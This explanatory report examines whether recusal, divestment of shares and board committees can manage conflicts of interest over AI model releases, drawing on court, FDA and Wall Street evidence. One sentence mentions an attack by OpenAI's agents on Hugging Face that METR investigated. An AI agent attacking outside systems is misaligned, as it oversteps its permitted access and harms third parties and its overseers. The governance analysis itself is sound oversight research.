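If she is right, asking judges to reflect harder on their own fairness will do little good, because the error arises during reflection. The legal test makes this worse by requiring judges, who cannot see their own situation from outside, to decide how it would look to a reasonable outsider. The Wisconsin result fits her account and Thorley's equally well. A judge convinced of her own fairness might well have disclosed the donation, thinking she had nothing to hide, and kept the case.

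Marbes therefore wants someone other than the challenged judge to decide whether that judge should step aside. The Brennan Center, a US legal policy institute, asks states to have neutral judges review recusal requests and to require written or stated reasons for the decisions. These reviewers could also be wrong, because the same blind spot leads people to exaggerate bias in others, and they might remove judges who would have been fair. When Thorley wrote his thesis in 2019, nobody had tested judges for the blind spot, though it would be surprising if they were immune.

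### Recusal when nobody can fill the seat

When a justice withdraws from a US Supreme Court case, the other eight can split four to four, which leaves the lower court's ruling in place and sets no precedent. The side that wants the ruling overturned needs five votes whether eight or nine justices sit, so a justice's absence has the same effect as a vote against that side. A recusal meant to keep the Court neutral can therefore help the side that won in the lower court.

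*Deciding Not to Decide* (2014) examines U.S. Supreme Court justices' recusals between 1946 and 2010. The justices withdrew from about 2.1% of cases on average, with individual rates from 0.06% for Justice Ginsburg to 6.2% for Justice Fortas. They withdrew more often when business interests were before the Court, when they had served less time, and when they had previously been Solicitor General, the lawyer who argues the government's cases. One would expect all three patterns from the recusal statute, which covers financial stakes and earlier work on a case. But the justices were less likely to withdraw when the vote was likely to be close, or when taking part was likely to advance their own policy goals.

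Supreme Court justices have a respectable reason for not recusing themselves from close cases. William Rehnquist argued in 1972 that they have a "duty to sit", because nobody can replace them and the Court exists to settle disputes. Congress replaced that duty with the reasonable-observer test two years later, but several justices have continued to cite the duty. It would explain why they avoid ties, but not why a justice would be more willing to stay when her own side stands to gain.

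The study cannot measure what share of conflicts leads to a recusal, because the justices do not reveal which conflicts they considered and dismissed. Fewer recusals in close cases could therefore partly reflect fewer conflicts in those cases, though there is no obvious reason to expect that.

Black and Epstein, whose earlier work the study cites, found that the Court divided evenly in fewer than 6% of the cases where a recusal made this possible, which is less often than expected by chance. If justices withdraw mainly when their votes aren't needed, the recusals that take place are the ones least likely to change the outcome. A rule requiring them to withdraw whenever they have a conflict could then have a much larger effect, including more deadlocks.

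### Company ties on drug advisory committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) consults committees of outside experts before it decides on many new drugs. The experts vote, and the agency usually follows their advice, though it does not have to. Many of the experts have worked for drug companies, because companies often hire the people who know most about a type of drug.

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at Food and Drug Administration Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined 221 meetings held between 2001 and 2004. More than a quarter of the members and voting consultants disclosed a conflict, but only about 1% stepped aside. When the researchers recounted the votes without the conflicted members, the result became less favourable to the drug under review in most meetings, but the majority decision stayed the same in every meeting.

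*Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) covered a longer period, 1997 to 2011, and separated different kinds of ties. Members with no financial ties voted for the company's product about 52% of the time. Members with ties only to that company did so about 63% of the time, and members who sat on its advisory board but not on a competitor's did so about 84% of the time. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no such bias, perhaps because someone who works for competing firms has little reason to favour one of them.

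These results are observational, and companies may recruit experts who already think well of their products. The tie would then reflect the expert's opinion rather than cause it. That distinction matters less for deciding who should vote, because a committee that includes experts with ties to a company would lean towards that company either way.

Simple arithmetic shows that the two studies are consistent. Suppose two members of a committee of twelve have ties only to the company, and each is 11 percentage points more likely to vote for its drug. Together they add about a fifth of a vote on average. If both sit on the company's advisory board, they add about two thirds of a vote. Either effect could change the result when the committee is evenly split, but most votes are not that close. A single decision-maker with the same 11-point bias would change the outcome in about one case in nine.

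### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosure is the usual alternative when an organisation wants to keep a conflicted expert. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested disclosure with jars of coins. People saw each jar briefly from a distance and guessed how much money it held, with suggestions from advisers who could examine it closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high. In half of the cases where advisers gained from high guesses, the guesser knew about this incentive.

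Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for getting others to guess high suggested about $20 when their incentive was secret and about $24 when it was disclosed. The guessers discounted the advice more when they knew about the incentive, but by less than the $4 that disclosure had added. As a result, disclosure made their guesses less accurate and earned the advisers more money.

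In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), the same researchers looked for the reasons. Some advisers exaggerated because they expected listeners to discount their advice. Others seemed to feel that giving a warning made biased advice acceptable. Listeners again discounted the biased advice too little, unless they could compare it directly with unbiased advice.

Disclosure works better when advisers can avoid the conflict altogether. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, gave advisers that choice and found that those who would have to disclose a conflict were more likely to avoid it before giving any advice. A judge cannot return a donation she spent on an election four years ago, and an employee cannot easily leave her employer, so they are more like the advisers who had no choice.

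Students guessing at coins have little at stake, and the advisers in these experiments had no professional reputation to protect, so the size of the effect could be quite different among doctors or engineers. But the experiments are evidence against the assumption that a listener who knows about a bias can correct for it. She would also need to know how large the bias is, which is rarely included in a disclosure.

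### What makes a recusal change the decision

Who rules on recusal requests largely determines how many recusals there are. But moving the decision to another judge may not be enough if that judge faces the same pressures. In Wisconsin, a request to withdraw must go through the judge in question before it reaches the district's chief judge. Elected judges who review their colleagues' recusals have usually raised campaign money themselves, and Thorley expects them to remove a colleague only in egregious cases.

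An automatic rule avoids this problem by removing discretion, but people can exploit it. In Utah, a donation of more than $50 triggers recusal, so a lawyer can make one to get rid of an unwelcome judge. Thorley has heard that lawyers in states with such rules at least consider doing this. Automatic rules also depend on complete information. US federal courts screen cases against judges' financial reports, but an investigation found at least 26 cases between 2011 and 2014 in which the judge owned shares in one of the companies involved.

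Thorley would prefer instead that the court's administrators, rather than the judge, tell both sides about donations, and that each side could then replace one judge early in the case without giving a reason. California and a number of other states already let parties replace a judge this way. The lawyer doesn't have to accuse anyone of bias and the judge has no say in the replacement, which deals with most of the pressures that kept lawyers and judges silent in Wisconsin.

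Recusal does the most good when the person with the conflict has a large say in the decision and her colleagues do not share the conflict. Removing one member of a large committee changes little because she has little effect on the result. Removing one person also changes little when most of the group shares her conflict, because the others will probably decide as she would have.

Recusal also requires a suitable replacement, and the Supreme Court has no substitute justices. Fewer than 1% of the new trial court cases that Thorley's team tracked had a lawyer who had given the presiding judge $200 or more, so a judge without a conflict was nearly always available, though sometimes only in the next county.

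Finally, a person can give up her vote and still shape the decision. The recount of the FDA votes excluded the conflicted members' ballots but not the effect of what they had said in the discussion beforehand, so it probably understates their influence. A judge who withdraws halfway through a case leaves her successor a record shaped by her rulings on which evidence to admit. Someone who gives up the final decision but still advises the person making it is in much the same position as the advisers in the coin-jar experiment, whose listeners knew about the conflict and still followed their advice too closely.

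## Would recusal work at an AI developer as it does in a court?

Recusal would probably do less at an AI developer than in a court, because most of the colleagues who could take over a release decision have the same stake in it. Two cases at OpenAI come close to recusal. The chief executive left the safety committee in 2024, and in 2026 a new member joined it while recusing himself from some of his government work. Neither man stepped aside from a decision to release a model, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has no rule on when anyone should. Other developers may have such rules without publishing them. Gibson and Caldeira, and later Thorley, tested how people react to judges, so any claim about outsiders' reactions to a recusal at an AI company is an inference.

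### Sam Altman leaves the safety committee

OpenAI's board set up the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, shortly after two leaders of the company's long-term safety research resigned. OpenAI (2024) named four directors to lead the committee, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, and gave seats to five senior staff in charge of safety, security and research. The committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's safety procedures and make recommendations to the full board, so Altman was helping to review procedures he was responsible for. Fortune (2024) predicted that his role could attract scrutiny. Tech.co's *Sam Altman Leaves OpenAI's Safety Committee but Accountability Still Questioned* (2024) reports that US senators and former employees criticised his role.

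On 16 September, OpenAI announced that the SSC would become an "independent Board oversight committee" with the power, along with the full board, to delay a release. Its chair would be Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, and its other members would be the head of the website Quora, a retired general and a former Sony executive. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) presented the change as a way to make safety governance independent, and mentioned neither Altman's departure nor conflicts of interest.

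Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*, wrote that Altman's removal was "seemingly" meant to address concerns about conflicts of interest. Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman* offers the same explanation just as tentatively, and TIME linked his departure to his role running the company's business operations. This is a reasonable guess, but OpenAI did not confirm it in its post.

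Altman left the committee altogether rather than recusing himself from a single decision. He stayed on the full board, which shares the oversight of launches, and remained chief executive. Under the *Preparedness Framework* of 2025, the chief executive or a designee makes the release decision. Separating the person who decides from the people who check the decision makes sense, but it did not remove the conflict of interest from the release decision.

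The board's chair and the technical staff left the committee along with Altman. Their departure made the committee more independent of management, but it left Kolter as the only AI researcher among the four members. OpenAI said its safety and security teams would keep in regular contact with the committee, so people who had held seats now advised it.

Outsiders were not fully convinced that the new committee was independent. heise online's *OpenAI founds independent body* calls it "(almost) independent", and Tech.co pointed out that it consisted of existing directors. Firstpost reported concerns that the committee might still avoid decisions that could seriously hurt OpenAI's commercial ambitions. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley had left the board after it fired Altman in November 2023 and then had to take him back. Before he left the committee, they argued in *The Economist* that self-regulation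 without outside oversight would prove "unenforceable".

These critics did not want Altman to stay on the committee, but they doubted that his leaving was enough, because the remaining members still sat on the board of a company with strong reasons to launch. The critics were journalists and former insiders, though, and their reactions may be weak evidence of the views of the wider public, most of whom probably never heard of the change.

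### Paul Christiano's recusal

In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. He had led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) until 2021. When he was appointed, he was advising the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models. The Foundation said in a footnote to its announcement that, as a government adviser, he would recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

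This recusal protects the government's judgement from Christiano's tie to OpenAI. It rightly also covers tests of rivals' models, because a director in OpenAI's group has an interest in how the government rates them. He can still take part in OpenAI's release decisions, which he joined the SSC to help oversee.

Because of the recusal, the government loses Paul Christiano for the work he knows best. His earlier government job was to design and conduct tests of the most advanced models, according to *Paul Christiano (Fed)*, a staff page at NIST, the agency that houses CAISI. The Foundation did not name anyone who would take over that work, or explain who would settle doubtful cases, such as a new testing standard for all developers that would affect OpenAI without being aimed at it.

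Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reports that the appointment could strengthen safety, but also that some observers suspect AI companies of hiring officials to influence regulation. (The newspaper also reports that Christiano had already left CAISI and was advising another office in the same government department, which does not match the Foundation's account.) Recusal only partly addresses this suspicion. It keeps Christiano away from OpenAI's business inside the government, but he still brings the company his government contacts and his knowledge of how the government tests models.

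In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (Christiano, 2026), Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 15% within three years and wrote that AI companies, including OpenAI, were not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He asked people to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

Some readers of Christiano's statement on LessWrong, an online forum, trusted him more than they trusted OpenAI. One thought it unethical to do technical work for the company but found Christiano's role defensible. He expected Christiano to leave and publicly explain why if it went wrong. Another reader was disappointed and wrote that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano and the commenter himself, to act with less integrity.

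Readers also asked whether Christiano owned shares and whether he could speak freely, neither of which a recusal could have settled. He replied that he had held no OpenAI equity when he joined the government and still held none. He had signed OpenAI's standard departure agreement, but disputed a critical account of what it meant. According to TIME, OpenAI said in 2024 that it would not enforce terms that barred former staff from criticising the company, after a public outcry over them.

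Christiano has other ties that could bear on OpenAI's decisions. He founded the research organisation that METR later split off from, and METR investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Under a rule as strict as the one for federal judges, he might have to recuse himself whenever the SSC considered a METR report, although he is probably one of the members best able to judge it.

### Four shareholders out of five

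Thorley's team found that Wisconsin's trial courts nearly always had another judge available who had no tie to the donor. At an AI developer, most of the people who know a model well enough to judge it work for the company, and many of them own shares in it. In the interview *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit*, Chan Loui, a specialist in non-profit law, explained the employees' 2023 campaign to bring Altman back by saying that "they all have an interest in the for-profit". She is probably right that most of them had something to lose, though some may simply have thought that the board was wrong.

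Suppose five people must sign off on a model. Four are technical experts, in biology, cybersecurity, model behaviour and safeguards, and all four own shares in the company. The fifth is a lawyer with a fixed salary and no shares. A strict recusal rule would exclude the four experts and leave only the lawyer to sign off.

If only the lawyer can vote, the company can't release anything under a rule that requires three approvals. If the rule instead lets releases proceed unless three members object, the lawyer can't stop one. The company would have to replace the four recused members or let the lawyer decide alone.

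Whether she would decide better than the full group depends on how the shareholders' mistakes are related. Suppose the model is unsafe, and a reviewer without shares would recognise this 80% of the time. Suppose owning shares lowers this to 69%, a drop of 11 percentage points, which is the size of the bias Pham-Kanter found among drug advisers with ties to one company. Both figures are illustrations. If the majority decides, the chances are as follows.

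| Who votes | Chance of stopping the unsafe model |
|---|---|
| Five reviewers without shares, each judging separately | 94% |
| The lawyer and four shareholders, each judging separately | 85% |
| The lawyer alone | 80% |
| The lawyer and four shareholders who always agree with one another | 69% |

If the four shareholders judge separately, recusal makes the decision slightly worse, because five people can catch one another's mistakes even when four of them are moderately biased. The lawyer alone would do better only if the shareholders' bias exceeded about 16 points. If the four always agree, recusal improves the decision, because their votes amount to a single biased opinion. A real group would probably fall between these cases. Its members would read the same test reports, talk to one another and work towards the same launch date, so they would tend to make the same mistakes, though not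 always.

The table overstates the lawyer's ability by assuming that she would recognise a dangerous model as often as an expert without shares. If she did so only 65% of the time, recusal would make the decision worse even when the four shareholders always agreed. No single person is likely to know enough about all the risks involved. Kolter told the Associated Press that the SSC deals with "the entire swath of safety and security issues" (Fortune, 2025). These range from help with weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that damage their users' mental health.

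The lawyer would therefore ask the four experts for advice and, like the guessers in the coin-jar experiments, might not allow enough for their bias. The company could hire outside experts instead, but they would need time to learn about the model and access to confidential results, and the company would choose and pay them. Repeating this for every launch would be slow and expensive, and a standing committee would probably be cheaper.

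### What a court has that a company lacks

A judge's conflict of interest is usually limited to a particular case. If one of her donors appears before her, she can hand over that case and hear the next one. An employee who owns shares in the developer has a stake in every release, so recusal would mean removing sign-off from her job.

A lawsuit also has two sides, and each has reason to look for a tie between the judge and its opponent. When a company considers a release, usually nobody present represents the people the model might harm, so a colleague would have to raise any conflict of interest. She might know about it, but she would be questioning someone she works with every day, possibly her own manager. The lawyers in Wisconsin never asked for a new judge, even though they were independent of the judge and had a client to represent.

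The biggest difference is that an AI company earns money from a release, whoever approves it, while a court does not normally earn more when one side wins. This conflict extends even to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit above OpenAI, which says it holds "a significant equity stake" in the company. One reader of Christiano's statement put the stake at 26%. Christiano owns no shares himself, but he is a director of the Foundation, which grows richer when the company does. That is a much weaker motive than personal gain, and the Foundation also has a mission to protect. Still, an outsider who wants a decision-maker with no link to OpenAI's revenue would not find one on the SSC.

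### How much goodwill AI companies start with

Goodwill towards the court reduced the damage from the judge's conflict in West Virginia, but AI companies seem to start with little goodwill. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports on a February 2026 survey that asked American adults how confident they were that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Of the 5,119 people surveyed, 59% had little or no confidence, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). In 2025, 53% of Americans had confidence in their state courts, though the two surveys' questions differ too much for an exact comparison.

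Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) scores institutions by taking the share of people who think an institution can be trusted to use AI responsibly and subtracting the share who think it can't. AI companies scored about −14, below healthcare providers (about −1) and banks (about −7) but above the federal government (about −28). AI companies scored above zero among people with higher incomes and among people in cities.

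In another poll, by Bentley University and Gallup, 31% of Americans said they did not trust businesses at all to use AI responsibly (Harici, *US public trust in artificial intelligence drops*). The question was about businesses in general, so it is weaker evidence about trust in AI developers. Gallup (2026) describes public trust as already low and finds that Americans' attitudes to AI have cooled after two years of improvement.

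Goodwill did not noticeably change how much recusal helped the West Virginia judge. If the same pattern holds for AI companies, they would lose more trust than a court does over a conflict of interest. Recusal would win back about the same amount for both, so it would restore a smaller share of the trust an AI company had lost.

But the comparison isn't straightforward, because many of the people in these polls presumably know that AI companies want to sell their models and already trust them less for it. They would learn little from news that a manager had stepped aside, so disclosing the conflict might reduce their trust less than such disclosures usually do. The recusal would also do little about the motive they distrust, since the company would still profit from the release.

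People may prefer outside testing to recusal. A majority of Americans favoured independent expert testing of AI in a 2025 Gallup survey, and 72% of respondents in a poll listed by Public Citizen supported having independent experts run safety tests. These results suggest that replacing one insider with another would not give most people what they want. They don't show that outside testing would earn more trust than recusal, because supporting an idea in a poll is easier than trusting its results.

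### When recusal is still worth having

A developer could introduce recusal quickly and at little expense, without any change to its pay system, its charter or the law. Recusal suits conflicts of interest that only one person has. OpenAI (2024) disclosed that Kolter was advising Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, when he joined OpenAI's board. If OpenAI were considering whether to rely on Gray Swan's tests, he could leave the decision to members without that tie. An engineer asked to assess a safeguard she designed could also step aside, as could a reviewer who is negotiating a job with a customer waiting for the model. In these cases, a developer is much more like a court, because colleagues don't share the conflict and at least one of them can probably do the work.

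Refusing to step aside can also hurt the person who refuses, as it did the judge in Thorley's survey. If AI companies face similar reactions, a reviewer with an obvious personal conflict would do well to withdraw before being asked. Even a company with little goodwill could benefit, because a public refusal would give people another reason to distrust it.

To get these benefits, a developer would need to settle the details before a launch depends on them. Someone outside the launch team should decide who has to step aside, because people overlook their own biases. Each reviewer needs a named substitute who works in the same field but doesn't have the same personal tie. A reviewer who withdraws could answer factual questions in writing, so that the others can use her knowledge without her arguing for an outcome. The company should record the reason for each recusal and publish it where it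 can, much as the OpenAI Foundation did in its footnote about Christiano.

A recusal should not make a release easier. If one of five reviewers withdraws and nobody replaces her, three approvals become harder to get, but so do three objections. A company that requires three objections to stop a launch could therefore weaken its safety check by asking a sceptical reviewer to step aside.

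## Could the conflict itself be removed by changing pay and shareholding?

A developer could remove its reviewers' financial conflict of interest by taking away their shares and launch bonuses, which they would keep under recusal. The best evidence that this might work comes from Wall Street, where a legal settlement in 2003 stopped investment banks from rewarding stock analysts for research that helped win business. Biased recommendations fell sharply at the banks that settled. But some of the best analysts left, and it is unclear whether investors trusted those banks more afterward.

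### People without a stake in the gravest decisions

In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders asks who should take part in decisions that carry some risk of disaster, up to human extinction. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most things a human can.) Saunders spent three years at OpenAI on teams preparing for AI systems smarter than their human supervisors. His first principle is to seek the broadest and most legitimate authority that circumstances allow, ideally including governments and the public. At a minimum, he wants the decision-makers to include people without a conflict of interest, so that those with vast amounts of money or power at stake never decide alone.

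This is less drastic than recusal, because the people with a conflict can stay and contribute what they know. But the panel of four shareholders and one lawyer described earlier would already meet the minimum, even though the shareholders could outvote the lawyer every time. A company that adopted the principle would therefore also need a rule about how many people without a conflict take part and what power their votes have.

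Saunders doubts that people who have spent years building a system and making it safe can think critically about what might go wrong with it. This doubt would apply to many of a developer's own safety staff even if they owned no shares, so selling shares would not fully satisfy him.

### Shares

The simplest rule would bar anyone who signs off on safety from owning shares, options or any other claim on the company's profits. Suppose a reviewer holds shares worth $2 million, and refusing a launch would cut the company's value by 3%. Refusing would cost her $60,000. Without the shares she would lose no money directly, though she would still face pressure from her manager and colleagues. The rule would also remove one reason for caution, which is that a disaster could make her shares worthless. That incentive is limited, though, because she can't lose more than $2 million on the shares, however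 many people the model harms.

New recruits can go without shares, while existing staff would have to sell theirs and turn down later grants. Shares in a private company can be hard to sell, and a reviewer waiting for a chance to sell has even more reason to want a successful launch. Staff should therefore finish selling before they start signing off on models.

A blind trust is a weaker substitute. The owner hands her shares to a trustee, who manages them without telling her what he buys or sells. If he soon exchanges them for other investments, the conflict ends. But if he can't sell them, she can guess that the trust still holds them, because she knows what she put in. The trust would then make her look independent without removing her stake.

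Christiano has said he holds no OpenAI equity, and Anthropic's trustees are meant to have no stake in Anthropic. It is less clear what equity is held by the staff who run the tests and write the reports. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has no disclosure rule, so outsiders can't tell from it how many members of the Safety Advisory Group hold shares. The sums can be large, since Saunders says departing employees stood to lose vested equity worth millions of dollars. A developer could publish the percentage of its reviewers who hold equity without naming anyone.

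### Pay and job security

A fixed salary gives a reviewer no direct gain from a particular launch. Bonuses could remain if they don't depend on launch dates, revenue or the company's profits. Paying a bonus for every danger found would create the opposite bias by rewarding reviewers who exaggerate. The company could instead reward reports that later evidence confirms, though that may take years to judge. Under either arrangement, a reviewer would still depend on the company for her job.

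Pay deferred for several years suits risks that emerge slowly. If the company can cancel the payment when a released model turns out to be dangerous, the reviewer has a reason to consider what happens after launch. But deferral doesn't remove the financial conflict if the payment is in shares, and it gives the employer leverage over the reviewer until the payment is made. The departure terms that OpenAI later said it would not enforce used such leverage, because staff who criticised the company risked losing their vested equity. Saunders points out that OpenAI could have fired a dissenting member of the Safety Advisory Group and then pressed her to sign an agreement not to discuss the dispute with the public or the government.

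Protection from dismissal addresses the organisational conflict. For example, a company could let only the board dismiss a reviewer, and only for misconduct or incompetence. But her manager could still ignore her or cut her budget.

A long, non-renewable term has a similar effect, because the reviewer doesn't have to please anyone to keep her seat. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group serve renewable one-year terms, which gives them a reason to please whoever decides on renewal.

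However, a reviewer whose term is ending needs another job and might favour a company that could offer her one, such as a customer waiting for the model or a rival that would gain from a delay. A waiting period before she can work elsewhere in the industry would weaken this temptation. It should probably also apply to better-paid jobs on the developer's own product side. Few experts would agree to wait without pay. The waiting period also wouldn't address the influence of her friendships or her attachment to the model.

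None of these rules changes the company's own interest in a release.

### The settlement with Wall Street

Investment banks help companies raise money, and many also employ analysts who advise investors on which shares to buy. According to *Securities Research* (2012), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, investigators found that bankers had evaluated analysts' performance, influenced their pay and implicitly promised clients favourable research. The conflict resembles the one at an AI developer because outsiders relied on the analyst's judgement, and her employer could earn more when it was favourable.

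Twelve banks settled with federal and state authorities in 2003 and 2004 for more than $1.4 billion. They had to physically separate analysts from bankers, restrict contact between them, and stop giving bankers a say in which companies analysts covered. They could no longer base analysts' pay, directly or indirectly, on investment banking revenue or on bankers' opinions of the analysts. Other banks had to follow new industry rules that were milder in some respects and that, for example, banned pay based on specific deals.

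At one point before 2001, analysts at banks and brokers issued 35 buy recommendations for every sell, but by June 2003 the ratio had fallen to 3 to 1. The decline began in mid-2000, well before the settlement, so the reforms can't have caused all of it.

Comparing analysts at the same time is more informative. *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) found that after the reforms, analysts whose employers had ties to a company were no more likely than others to issue optimistic recommendations about it, but were still reluctant to issue pessimistic ones. One possible reason is that banks could still link analysts' pay to overall profits, of which investment banking can be a large part. After a similar change at an AI developer, reviewers might stop overpraising a model but still hesitate to call it unsafe.

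Larocque (2017), in *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias*, summarises a study covering 1998 to 2009 that she wrote with two colleagues. They counted more kinds of ties between banks and companies than earlier researchers, including bond issues and advice on mergers, and compared each recommendation with the median for the same stock. The bias of analysts with ties at the twelve banks fell by as much as 81% after the settlement and had disappeared by the end of the period. Strong bias persisted at the other banks.

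Larocque and her co-authors think that the investigation and punishment gave the twelve banks more to lose from biased research, and that the industry rules alone achieved little. The settlement's stricter terms could also explain the difference. The twelve banks changed pay, supervision and office space together, so the study can't show how much the pay rule contributed. But a developer that adopts a pay rule voluntarily, with nobody to punish a breach, looks more like the banks where the bias persisted.

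### Less bias, but less information

Kadan and colleagues also found that recommendations became less informative overall. Optimistic ones became rarer and more informative, while neutral and pessimistic ones became more common and less informative. Many brokerage houses had also moved from five ratings to three, which made it harder for analysts to distinguish a good stock from an excellent one.

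Researchers disagree about whether investors found analysts' recommendations more informative after the reforms. The GAO reviewed four studies of this question, including the one by Kadan and colleagues. Three found that changes in recommendations were less informative or about as informative as before, and one found that the market reacted more strongly to analysts' advice. Officials at one money manager told the GAO that research had become more independent "but not necessarily better".

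A reviewer who has no stake in the launch but understands the model poorly could produce the same result. Her sign-off would be honest but not very informative.

### Did investors trust the analysts more?

The scandals clearly damaged trust. MediaPost's *Confidence, Concern and Distrust Headline Individual Investors Attitudes* reports that, before the settlement, 78% of surveyed investors had less trust in analysts' recommendations because of recent events. Later surveys used different questions, so we can't tell from them how much of that trust returned. Investors rated banks' research 5.67 out of 10 in 2003, barely up from 5.55 a year earlier, according to Institutional Investor's *The 2003 All-America Research Team* (2003).

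The Securities Industry Association's *Annual SIA Investor Survey* (2004) found that 57% of investors had at least moderate confidence that the industry's reforms would reduce abuses, up from 48% in 2003. But 69% called greed a big problem, compared with 42% in 1999. The industry commissioned the survey, which covered brokers and funds as well as analysts. The 2004 edition left out an item on the quality of stock research. In an April 2005 poll reported by Investment Executive, 40% of investors were unaware of the settlement.

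*Did Small Investors Benefit from the Global Settlement?* (Dong, 2011) measures investors' confidence in analysts by how much trading in a stock rose when an analyst changed a recommendation. By this measure, confidence fell during the investigations and then rose above its earlier level, especially among small investors. On average, small investors lost money on these trades before the reforms and made money afterward. But confidence rose only in banks outside the settlement. Dong suggests that the scandal had damaged the reputations of the twelve banks in the settlement.

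This fits badly with Larocque's results. The twelve banks did the most to reduce their bias, but investors gained confidence only in the other banks, which stayed biased. Trading volume is a rough measure of trust, and the comparison between the two groups was an additional test in Dong's dissertation, so the finding calls for some caution. But if it's right, investors responded more to the banks' names than to the quality of the advice.

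Small investors may have had little information beyond the analysts' recommendations. Institutional Investor's *After Regulators Cracked Down, Wall Street Banks Cleaned Up Their Research* describes a study of 3,563 "top picks", the stocks that analysts recommend most strongly. Unlike ordinary investors, institutions could tell good picks from bad ones. Institutions pay for research and can question the analysts, much as a large business customer can test an AI model more thoroughly than a member of the public can.

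In December 2025, the US securities regulator, the SEC, agreed to drop the settlement's remaining restrictions, and a court approved (*Global Research Analyst Settlement*, 2025). Robert Cook, in *Time to Move On*, argues that an industry-wide rule now serves the same purpose, since it bars bankers from influencing analysts' pay. Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, objected, particularly to losing the requirement that a chaperone monitor all contact between analysts and bankers. Cook heads FINRA, which wrote the industry rule, so he has a reason to defend it. But he notes that in 2014 analysts at several of the banks in the settlement broke the rules on soliciting business, with the chaperones still in place.

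### Would the experts stay, and would anyone listen to them?

Wall Street's experience supports the fear that scarce experts would leave. In *Regulations and brain drain*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2019) studied star analysts, whom institutional investors had voted among the best in their field. The share of the investment banks' stars who left this kind of research rose from 5.1% before the reforms to 11.8% afterwards. Departures didn't rise at firms with little or no investment banking business. The leavers' recommendations had moved share prices more than their replacements' did, so investors probably lost useful research.

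The star analysts may have left because they were paid less, rather than because of how they were paid. At one large bank, the median analyst's pay fell by 44% between 2001 and 2005, from about $1.15 million to $647,500, while base salaries hardly changed. The reforms also barred banks from using investment banking revenue to pay for research. AI developers face no such restriction, so they could replace shares with cash of similar value. Some experts would still refuse, because they would lose the chance of their shares multiplying in value. But the rule need only cover the few people who sign, and the company could still consult experts who own shares about technical questions. Saunders also urges researchers to consider working in government or civil society rather than at AI companies, which would increase the supply of experts who have never owned shares in one.

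A reviewer without shares might also lose influence. Colleagues who stand to gain from the launch could treat her as an outsider and stop telling her about problems early. An analyst publishes her recommendation to investors, but a safety reviewer may only be able to advise the chief executive, who can ignore her even if the pay rule makes her advice honest. The company could compensate by giving her the right to see all the evidence and requiring her signature before the launch.

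Loyalty and belief in the mission are harder to remove. Saunders describes people who justify risky steps by arguing that the world will be better off if their company wins the race to build advanced AI. Someone who believes this will want her company to stay ahead whether or not she owns shares in it.

The bias that lingered at the twelve banks appears to have come from analysts hired before the settlement, and those who joined later showed none. Old habits or loyalties apparently outlasted the change in the rules, but new staff didn't pick them up. This suggests that hiring new people and setting fixed terms may do more than buying out the shares of long-serving staff. This approach may work less well at an AI developer, where a new recruit may have joined because she already believed in the mission.

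## Can a board committee stop a release that management wants?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a board committee, has the formal power to stop a release that management wants, even when the model falls within the company's own risk limits. The committee's chair testified in May 2026 that it had formally asked for a delay twice. OpenAI hasn't said which models these were, how long they were delayed, or how strongly management wanted to launch them. Changing how reviewers are paid can make their advice more honest, but a chief executive can still ignore it unless someone can overrule that decision.

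### Three versions of one committee

The committee began in May 2024 with the chief executive as a member. It could only make recommendations to the board on safety and security, according to Carrier Management (2024). Gil Luria, an investment analyst quoted in the same article, expected the committee to "help streamline product development while maintaining accountability".

In September 2024, Sam Altman left OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, and the committee gained the power to delay a release. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* says the committee and the full board had reviewed the safety assessment of the o1 model. OpenAI didn't say whether they had asked for any changes.

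The present arrangement dates from October 2025. OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company committed to a public purpose as well as to profit. Because a non-profit controlled the business, the attorneys general of California and Delaware could object. The two attorneys general obtained 20 concessions in exchange for their consent, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers who had opposed the restructuring. One concession made the SSC a committee of the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, rather than of the company.

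The campaigners at Not For Private Gain still objected to OpenAI's restructuring, but their *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome a substantial improvement on the company's original proposal.

### What the agreement allows the committee to do

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the powers of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee in the most detail. The committee oversees safety and security in the development and deployment of models. It can require safeguards, including halting a release, even where OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit it. The company and the Foundation must also sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security.

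OpenAI has to show this contract to the attorney general but not to the public, so outsiders don't know which actions need the committee's approval. Not For Private Gain asks, for example, whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

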